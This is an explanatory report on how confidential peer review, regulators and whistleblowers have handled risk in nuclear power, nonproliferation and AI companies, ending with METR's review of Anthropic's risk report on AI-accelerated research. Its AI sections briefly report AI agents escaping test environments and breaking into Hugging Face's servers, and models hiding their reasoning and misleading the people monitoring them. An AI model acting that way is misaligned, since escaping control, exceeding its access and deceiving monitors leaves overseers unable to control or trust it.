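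INPO then grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. At the time of the oil-spill inquiry, about 40% of sites had a 1, 40–50% had a 2 and the rest had a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president shows all the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a private room, and an executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes one chief executive who called this "management by embarrassment".

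The people with the most influence over a plant can see its grades, although the public cannot. The grades also affect costs, because the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges lower premiums for sites with top grades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has access too. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports on their plants but could not take copies or use them as a basis for regulatory action.

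INPO's early experience supports the argument that confidentiality encourages candour. It first sent its reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), read dozens of them and concluded that the reviewers were "pulling their punches" because chief executives worried about who would read the reports. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a later head of INPO, said that this led to more open discussions, though he had an interest in defending the policy. INPO went on showing the grades to other executives, so it could get franker reports without giving up peer pressure.

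Secrecy could also leave the public less informed. When INPO had already warned the industry about a hazard, the NRC sometimes decided not to issue its own notice, which the public could have read. The GAO counted about 12 such cases in two years, while the NRC issued about 180 notices. The public could still read plants' reports of individual events, but might not learn that other plants could have the same problem.

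### Peach Bottom

Rees used the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania as an example of INPO's power over a company that resisted it. In Taylor and Wolak's summary, several bad reviews and a stern letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, did not get Philadelphia Electric's managers to act. INPO then formed an industry panel, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push out its top managers.

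Pate's own chronology gives a larger role to the regulator and to insiders. It comes from a confidential letter to the board dated 11 January 1988, which the company's president later forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). After an inspection in December 1984, INPO told the chief executive that performance was declining. A year later it gave the plant a grade of 5. The NRC reports that it imposed a $200,000 penalty for operators' errors in June 1986. INPO found some improvement that autumn and improved the plant's grade to 4.

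In late 1986 the company brought in six General Electric engineers to make the control room more professional. The engineers complained to managers about the operators' behaviour and, when that failed, told the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. In the company's internal investigation, witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

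The oil-spill commission says that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate did not claim this. INPO's private warnings had reached the top of the company more than two years before the shutdown, but the danger continued. Confidentiality also did not make the company candid. In November 1987 senior managers told the industry panel that things were going well, and in December they at first refused to let INPO see the internal investigation.

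INPO had more influence over who ran the company. In the January letter, Pate wrote that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable for the failures and that the company needed to hire managers from outside. INPO also asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. According to the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, Austin resigned on 3 February, after the criticism became public. On 7 March the company announced that its chief executive would retire the next month, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988).

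INPO had criticised these managers privately for three years, but they left within about three months of its appeal to a wider audience. The plant had also been closed for most of a year by then, so the letter was not the only pressure on the board. Peach Bottom is therefore better evidence that private pressure works with a regulator's support than that it works alone.

### Whether INPO made plants safer

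US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The economists David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell found that unplanned shutdowns became less likely after the accident. Taylor and Wolak note that the plants that had been most at risk of these shutdowns improved the most. One would expect this if INPO put the most pressure on the worst performers.

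But the NRC increased its own inspections after the accident, and in the late 1980s it closed several plants for years. Every US utility with a nuclear plant had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so researchers have no similar non-members to compare them with. Taylor and Wolak also mention mergers, better-standardised procedures and electricity pricing that rewarded owners for running their plants more. INPO probably helped, but nobody has established how much.

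Running time is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a plant that postpones an inspection runs for longer.

### Davis-Besse

In 2001, engineers at another US plant found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that guide control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked to wait until it refuelled the reactor on 30 March 2002, according to Public Citizen's *NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy's License for Davis-Besse Reactor*.

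NRC staff thought this too risky and drafted an order to shut the plant. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the official in charge of reactors signed the order and the commissioners received it on 21 November. The NRC never issued it and let the plant run until 16 February.

In March 2002, workers found a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid. Boric acid, which the plant added to its cooling water to control the nuclear reaction, had leaked out and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the water, which was at high pressure when the reactor was running.

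The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because of its cost to FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. The commissioners disagreed. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), accepted part of one of the five findings and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". An official in the inspector general's office told ENR that the office's report did not accuse the staff of sacrificing public safety. CBS News reported that engineers who advised the GAO thought the NRC's reasons for the delay "lacked credibility".

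The extra six weeks probably mattered less than the years in which nobody noticed the corrosion. The NRC said it would have closed the plant immediately if it had known about the hole, according to Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002). But GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that NRC inspectors had seen signs of leaks and corrosion without recognising their importance. Bell's *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (2004) describes an NRC memorandum that acknowledged an "institutional failure" during the plant's refuelling in April 2000. INPO's reviews did not prevent the corrosion either.

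Disclosing more of the NRC's routine assessments would not have helped, because just before the discovery the NRC gave Davis-Besse the best rating on all 17 performance indicators. FirstEnergy had also misled the agency. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements about the plant. Publishing the draft order in November 2001 might have made it harder for the NRC to back down, but even then the inspection would have happened only weeks earlier.

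### Millstone

At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, an insider complained about a practice that the regulator already knew about. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, noticed that the company was moving all of one reactor's fuel into a storage pool during refuelling, although its safety analysis assumed that it would normally move only a third. The company also began moving the fuel sooner after shutdown than its licence allowed, while the fuel was still very hot. If the cooling equipment had failed, the water in the pool might have boiled.

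Galatis pressed managers about this for well over a year before going to the NRC in 1994. NRC staff had known for years that the company was unloading all the fuel but had not stopped it. In August 1995 Galatis and a campaign group filed a formal petition against the company. On 4 March 1996 *Time* put Galatis on its cover, and by the end of that month all three Millstone reactors were out of service. The NRC required its commissioners to vote before any could restart. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never did.

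The petition had begun to have an effect before the article appeared. One of the reactors had stopped for refuelling in November 1995, and the NRC had put the plant on its watch list in January 1996. But publicity probably made it much harder for the NRC to accept a quick repair. The agency went on to demand evidence that the whole plant complied with its licence, which took the company years to provide.

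Critics thought the problem went beyond one plant. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an NRC official who said in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". But the NRC closed Peach Bottom in 1987, so its willingness to act seems to have varied from case to case.

### Tokyo Electric

In Japan, officials took two years to act on an insider's report and revealed the informant's identity to the company. Kei Sugaoka had inspected reactors for General Electric, a contractor to Tokyo Electric. In July 2000 Sugaoka wrote to Japan's trade ministry that Tokyo Electric had concealed damage found at its Fukushima Daiichi plant in 1989. Officials asked the company about the allegation and gave it material that identified Sugaoka. NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots prevents such disclosure by removing names before it passes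 on a report.

Tokyo Electric did not cooperate fully, and the investigation made little progress until General Electric began to help. On 29 August 2002 Japan's nuclear safety agency announced that Tokyo Electric might have falsified or concealed inspection results in 29 cases. The company's president and chairman resigned. By mid-April 2003 all 17 of its reactors had stopped for inspections and repairs.

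The private stage therefore lasted about 25 months, and the shutdowns were complete less than eight months after the public announcement. In practice, the company needed local governors' agreement to restart the reactors, and disclosure gave the governors a reason to resist. But many of the concealed cracks posed no immediate danger, so the shutdowns were fast as much because the company had lost public trust as because of the risk from the reactors.

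Passing on Sugaoka's name could also have discouraged later informants. An agency that needs a company's help to check an allegation may struggle to hide the source, especially if only a few people saw the damage. But the agency could have ordered a general inspection of the equipment, or sought the contractor's records first.

### North Korea's plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It cannot shut down facilities, so its task is harder than that of a regulator that can. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel, all in 1990. Inspectors took dust samples from North Korea's equipment and analysed them confidentially.

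The samples could reveal when someone had separated the plutonium. One form of it, plutonium-241, slowly decays into americium-241, with a half-life of 14.3 years. Chemists remove the americium when they separate plutonium, and it then begins to build up again. The time since separation, in years, is therefore about

t = ln(1 + A/P) ÷ 0.0485,

where A is the number of americium-241 atoms in the sample and P is the number of plutonium-241 atoms. The ratio A/P is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. The North Korean samples had different ages, which suggested that the country had also separated plutonium in 1989 and 1991.

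The agency asked to examine two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding waste from this work, but North Korea refused. In February 1993 its director, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, and US officials showed the agency's board satellite photographs of the sites in a closed meeting. The board supported Blix. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons.

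Confidential inspection exposed a false declaration and led to a formal demand within ten months. The board then referred the case to the United Nations Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. China, which could have vetoed sanctions, abstained.

In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze on North Korea's plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, so detection helped reduce the risk for a time. But the special inspection never took place, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

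### Iran's undeclared sites

On 14 August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington about secret Iranian nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. US intelligence agencies were reportedly already watching the sites. The public disclosure made it difficult for Iran or the International Atomic Energy Agency to avoid the subject, and the agency's director visited Natanz in February 2003.

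Iran's agreement with the agency required it to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building the Natanz plant in secret was not necessarily a violation. But the inspections that followed uncovered clear breaches, including Iran's failure to declare uranium it had imported in 1991. Iran delayed sampling at a workshop in Tehran for months and renovated the building, but inspectors still found particles of highly enriched uranium there. In November 2003 the agency reported that Iran had concealed nuclear activities for 18 years.

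Iran had agreed the month before to suspend uranium enrichment, in a deal with Britain, France and Germany. The exile group's statement therefore led to action within 14 months, although the US invasion of neighbouring Iraq may also have influenced Iran. Iran resumed enrichment in 2006. The agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council that February, and the first sanctions followed in December, more than four years after the press conference.

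Detection did not bring lasting compliance in either country because exposure harmed the government less than giving up its programme would have. A US utility that resigned from INPO would still have to obey the NRC, but a state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. The governments that could have imposed heavier penalties also disagreed about whether to do so.

### When peer pressure works

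INPO's members had an unusually strong reason to police one another. Three Mile Island had convinced them that another accident could close every nuclear plant, since other kinds of power station could replace them. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of Detroit Edison told fellow chief executives. US law also requires reactor owners to help pay for a serious accident at another company's plant, so they are in effect Devanney's "insurers of each other". Banks have a smaller shared stake. A failure can spread from one to another, but a healthy bank may also win customers from a failing rival, and governments are unlikely to shut down the whole industry.

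The regulator was just as important. Philadelphia Electric ran Peach Bottom for more than a year after the plant received a grade of 5, and stopped only when the NRC ordered it to. Claims Journal reported that INPO worked because of chief executives' involvement and private peer review, not federal authority, but that may be true only of companies that care about their grades.

Two examples from the oil-spill commission suggest what can happen when regulators rely on companies to regulate themselves. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, and its chairman called the design "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities, the same kind of companies that made the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations work, persuaded the government to rely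 on a voluntary plan for coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

The industry's small size also made peer pressure easier to apply. By 2011 only 26 utilities ran US nuclear plants, so their chief executives could meet in one room and would notice if one of them failed to improve. They also agreed on what good performance looked like. INPO could compare plants on measures such as radiation exposure and emergency shutdowns because most plants used similar technology and faced similar problems.

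The oil-spill commission recommended a safety institute for offshore drilling, but warned that rigs and drilling conditions vary more than reactors do and that companies might refuse to show competitors their technology. At a Hoover Institution seminar, Ellis and other participants saw similar obstacles in finance, where firms compete more directly and guard their trade secrets. They thought shared work on stress tests might be more practical.

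Some of these conditions are now weakening in the nuclear industry. Taylor and Wolak warned that wholesale electricity markets give owners a reason to keep running a plant when they should shut it down. In Texas in 2011, a reactor that cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run could sell its power for as much as $3,000 per megawatt-hour during a shortage. Owners had much less to gain from taking such a risk when regulators set prices to cover costs.

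New companies may also feel less bound by the old arrangement. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The NRC is planning fewer plant inspections, which its chairman justifies partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Participants in a roundtable summarised in *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2026) were concerned that recent developments had also challenged the NRC's independence.

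If the NRC relies more on INPO while new companies stay outside it, some reactors could get less oversight from both. Insurers may fill part of the gap, since they use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

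## Surveys and counts of insiders who report

Reactors at Peach Bottom, Millstone and Tokyo Electric closed after insiders told regulators what was wrong. Inquiries cannot show how often this happens, but surveys and counts of cases give broader evidence.

### Who exposes fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, identified who revealed each reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19%, industry regulators 16%, the media 14%, auditors 14% and the SEC 6%. Others, such as stock analysts and short sellers, revealed the rest. People whose job was to look for fraud found 35% of the cases before a 2002 law tightened corporate oversight, and slightly more than half afterwards.

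Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) reach the same conclusion in the published version, and explain the pattern partly by who has access to information and who gains from revealing it. Employees have the best access but often suffer for using it. Of the employees the researchers could name, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities.

Money seems to offset some of this. The False Claims Act lets a private citizen sue a company that has defrauded the US government and keep part of what the government recovers. These suits are most common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries where they could not expect a reward. The researchers found no sign that the rewards had increased frivolous suits.

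These shares cover only the frauds that came to light. In a later study, the same three economists examined companies that had to find new auditors, and came under unusual scrutiny, when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. More frauds came to light at those companies than at others, and the economists inferred that only about a third of frauds are normally detected. If so, employees exposed roughly 6% of all frauds. The count may also understate employees' role, because when an insider secretly gives documents to a reporter, as happened at Wirecard, the fraud can be counted as one the media exposed.

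### Which channel insiders try first

Most insiders report internally first. In a 2011 survey of US workers by the Ethics Resource Center, a research group, 18% of those who reported misconduct ever went outside their company, and most of those had already told someone inside it. Only 2% reported solely to outsiders. According to several SEC annual reports, about 80% of employees who received whistleblower awards had raised the matter internally or understood that their managers already knew.

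The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records from the largest provider of company hotlines and found that firms with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. A busy hotline may therefore mean that employees trust it, although well-run firms may have both more reports and fewer lawsuits.

The rate of retaliation by employers is hard to measure. In the same series of surveys, the share of reporters who said they had suffered retaliation was 22% in 2011, 21% in 2013, 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Retaliation is unlikely to have almost quadrupled in seven years, so much of the increase probably comes from changes in how the surveys asked about it. Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as retaliation, and an employer would often describe the same event differently.

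Much of the misconduct in these surveys is also fairly ordinary, such as bullying or false timesheets. An employee who sees a colleague faking expenses knows that it is wrong and that the company has a rule against it. Someone who sees a disturbing test result may not know whether anything is wrong or whether a rule applies, so the surveys are a poor guide to how often people report emerging risks.

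### Paying for tips

Congress created the SEC's award programme in 2010, after the agency had ignored detailed warnings about Madoff. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), people whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receive 10% to 30% of the money.

The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It awarded over $255 million to 47 people that year, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). In fiscal 2025 it paid just over $60 million to 48 people, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). The average award fell from about $5.4 million to $1.3 million. A few very large cases can change the average substantially, but the agency had also lost 17% of its staff and its enforcement had slowed. It rejected all 24 claims it decided in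 the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

Tips seem to speed up enforcement. Andrew Call and colleagues (2018) matched employees' complaints to the government with enforcement actions for false company accounts. When a whistleblower was involved, regulators started proceedings sooner and the penalties were larger. Employees may be more willing to come forward when the evidence is strong, which would produce the same pattern even if their tips made no difference. Jaron Wilde (2017) found that companies were less likely to misreport their accounts for at least two years after an employee's allegation.

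Faster proceedings are still not quite timely action, because a fraud has usually cost investors money by the time there is something to penalise. The awards also depend on a fine, which requires someone to have broken a rule. New York City's council is considering a similar scheme, under which whistleblowers would receive part of any fine on an AI company. An employee who revealed a dangerous but lawful advance would earn nothing under it. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that bounties, private lawsuits and other penalties would together create a substantial risk of litigation.

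### What the law protects at AI companies

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes some way towards meeting this complaint. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or from using contracts to silence them. The protection has three main limits:

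- **Who may report:** only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly for reports of lawbreaking.
- **Whom they may tell:** the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Journalists are not on the list, and neither are outside evaluators.
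- **What they may report:** a violation of SB 53 itself, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, but not proof.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

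US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors in any role who report to managers, regulators, law enforcement or members of Congress. They could report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal AI technology, and any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

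The table applies both texts to some hypothetical reports. No court had settled these points, so the answers are readings of the wording.

| What the insider reports to an official | SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer is breaking its own published safety framework | Covered | Covered if the breach leaves a serious danger unaddressed |
| Thieves could easily copy an unreleased model | Covered only if this creates a catastrophic risk | Covered |
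| A model gives expert help with a biological weapon and the safeguards do not work | Covered | Covered |
| A model has sharply accelerated the company's AI research, and the company has followed every rule | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

The last report concerns a capability gain (a measured rise in what an AI system can do). Faster research does not by itself cause deaths or amount to an escape, so the employee would have to explain how it creates a specific danger, for example, that three-month safety tests no longer finish before the next model is ready. The employee would have a slightly better argument under the federal bill, since they might reasonably believe that carrying on as before was not an appropriate response, but someone deciding whether to risk a career would want more certainty.

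Drug safety law avoids a similar problem by requiring manufacturers to report serious, unexpected events whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused them. A whistleblower law could protect anyone who tells an official about a measured gain above a set size, and let the official decide whether it is dangerous.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It then let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

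OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026), but it did not publish the details.

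The researchers gave their own account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking a story to the press about models that are harder to monitor. Each also answered the reason that the company had given:

- **Korbak** was told, with nothing in writing, that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way.
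- **Balesni** was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He said that he never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed.
- **Wang** was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. After opening a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

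Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. METR declined to comment, and Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a rule about information while doing honest safety work, especially if the rules are new. In a survey, the three dismissed employees would probably all say they had suffered retaliation, while OpenAI's records would show only breaches of policy.

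SB 53 might not have helped Korbak or Balesni even if their account is entirely correct. They were discussing safety with an outside organisation, but the only external reports the law protects are those to the attorney general or a federal authority. Either may understand the evidence less well than METR does. A company that invites evaluators in could fill this gap by stating in writing what its staff may tell them, which was one of Korbak and colleagues' requests.

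OpenAI responded that it strongly agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. The researchers worried that their former colleagues would now be afraid to speak. Nobody has measured that effect, and it would be hard to detect, because there is no record when an employee decides not to raise a concern.

### The resignations

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X. Coxon wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling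 with our lives* that within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators more access. Late that month, President Trump signed an agreement on voluntary safety steps that largely lets the companies police themselves. On 5 October, Coxon and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind testified to the New York City Council. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited other insiders to come forward publicly or in confidence.

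The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) also credits Coxon with uniting three senators behind a bill that would let regulators require safety tests and block dangerous models. It argues that earlier warnings failed because nobody inside the companies had confirmed them so quickly. This explanation is plausible, but the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed people, and NPR reports that it contributed to Coxon's decision to resign. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter calling for a slower pace. The resignation probably increased the pressure on politicians and executives, but it is impossible to say by how much.

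Most of these responses were promises, hearings or proposals, which reduce risk only if they lead to action. The clearest immediate step came earlier, during the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards. Both companies were responding to specific incidents that their own engineers could investigate. Coxon offered an insider's judgement of the whole industry, which can change the political mood but is too general to show engineers which test to stop.

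SB 53 would probably not have protected Coxon's posts. Coxon worked on the early stage of training, not on managing safety incidents, and addressed the public instead of an official.

### Staff fears about unreleased models

On 24 November, more than two dozen anonymous sources gave Axios a more specific warning. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

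With so many sources, it is unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the story. The number of sources also suggests that the dismissals at OpenAI had not silenced everyone, although some sources worked outside the two companies. But the public report included no test results that an outside expert could check, and readers could not tell how many sources had seen the models themselves.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The new requirements and the delay came before the article appeared, so its publicity cannot have caused them. Internal warnings may have, but neither company said what prompted the steps. Anthropic also pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which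 matters because some employees wanted to reserve the strongest models for the companies' own use. Customers and outside researchers could not then notice a problem, and the public would depend even more on insiders.

Some employees may have reported the same concerns to California's attorney general without the public knowing yet. SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymous totals of such reports every year, starting in January 2027.

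## What happened to evidence of faster AI progress

The Axios article of 24 November reported employees' fears about unreleased models, but no measurements. Earlier that month METR, the evaluation group that had also examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face break-in, had published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. This is the best-documented case so far in which an AI company shared evidence of capability gains with an outside evaluator and some of that evidence then reached the public.

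### How AI speeds up AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. Researchers improve a model by thinking of a change, writing the code, testing it on expensive chips and keeping the change if it works. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. A better model gives more help with the next one, so the gains can compound. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which this compresses many years of progress into months.

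Progress does not speed up as much as researchers do, because experiments also need computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the difference with a simple model. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study or see the redacted evidence.) A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add. If c is the growth from computing power and a the growth from better algorithms, doubling the total without faster growth in computing power means speeding up the algorithms by a factor x, where

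c + xa = 2(c + a), so x = 2 + c/a.

If algorithms and computing power contribute equally, x is 3, and if algorithms contribute twice as much, x is 2.5. Cotra also estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because AI may not explain the whole acceleration. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers' labour has to become x² times as productive, which is 4 to 9 times for x between 2 and 3. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 times because the easy ideas run out sooner.

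That makes it important to know what a reported "speed-up" measures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* measured how much code the company's engineers produced. Tom's Hardware reported the results of an internal test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. METR looked at informal polls of Anthropic's staff and at scores on standard tests, called benchmarks.

| What is measured at Anthropic | Reported speed-up | Main weakness |
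|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer | 8 times the level of earlier years (spring 2026) | Counts quantity, not quality |
| Staff's view of their own speed | About 12 times (October 2026) | Informal polls by emoji |
| Training code optimised by AI | About 3 times (May 2025), 52 times (April 2026) | One narrow task |
| Growth in benchmark scores | About 1.9 times (since October 2025) | Mostly tasks that are easy to grade |

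Anthropic said that the figure for code almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that it still implied more than a doubling of each researcher's total output, provided the new code was as good as the old. Others at METR disagreed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had also questioned an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain, calling it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do everything four times as fast.

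Industry totals can also mislead because their growth can speed up simply when a faster-growing company gains share. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share rose, combined growth would have accelerated even if neither company's growth did.

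Benchmark scores are the most direct of these measures because they track what the research produces instead of how busy the researchers are. They are also the lowest, as Cotra's model would predict.

### Two versions of one risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of the models it had as of 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company's view that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. METR read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate of the speedup there was just below a factor of two, and that it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

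According to Brinsa, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version of the report. METR considered "roughly two" more informative for readers than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

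The public wording was consistent with the company's central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the doubt readers would most have wanted to know about. If an estimate of 1.97 is as likely to be too low as too high, the true figure has a nearly 50% chance of exceeding 2. Anthropic thought the chance was lower, but high enough to mention in private.

The factor of two mattered because Anthropic had made it a warning threshold in its safety policy. According to Cotra, crossing the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect its models' capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI plausibly be the cause. Anthropic wrote this wording itself, and the contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) list an "updated threshold" for AI research among the changes since the previous report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic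 Risk Report*, found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable, and argued that companies should need very good reasons to change a threshold they may be about to cross.

METR published two assessments on 5 November. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The same week, Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it.

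The filing was closer to the private version than the August report had been. Securities law may have contributed, since a company can be liable to investors for leaving out a material risk. But three months had also passed, and Anthropic may have become more confident that progress had sped up.

METR had seen a similar problem in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. METR (2026) agreed then that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Six months after that review, METR found signs of such a speedup.

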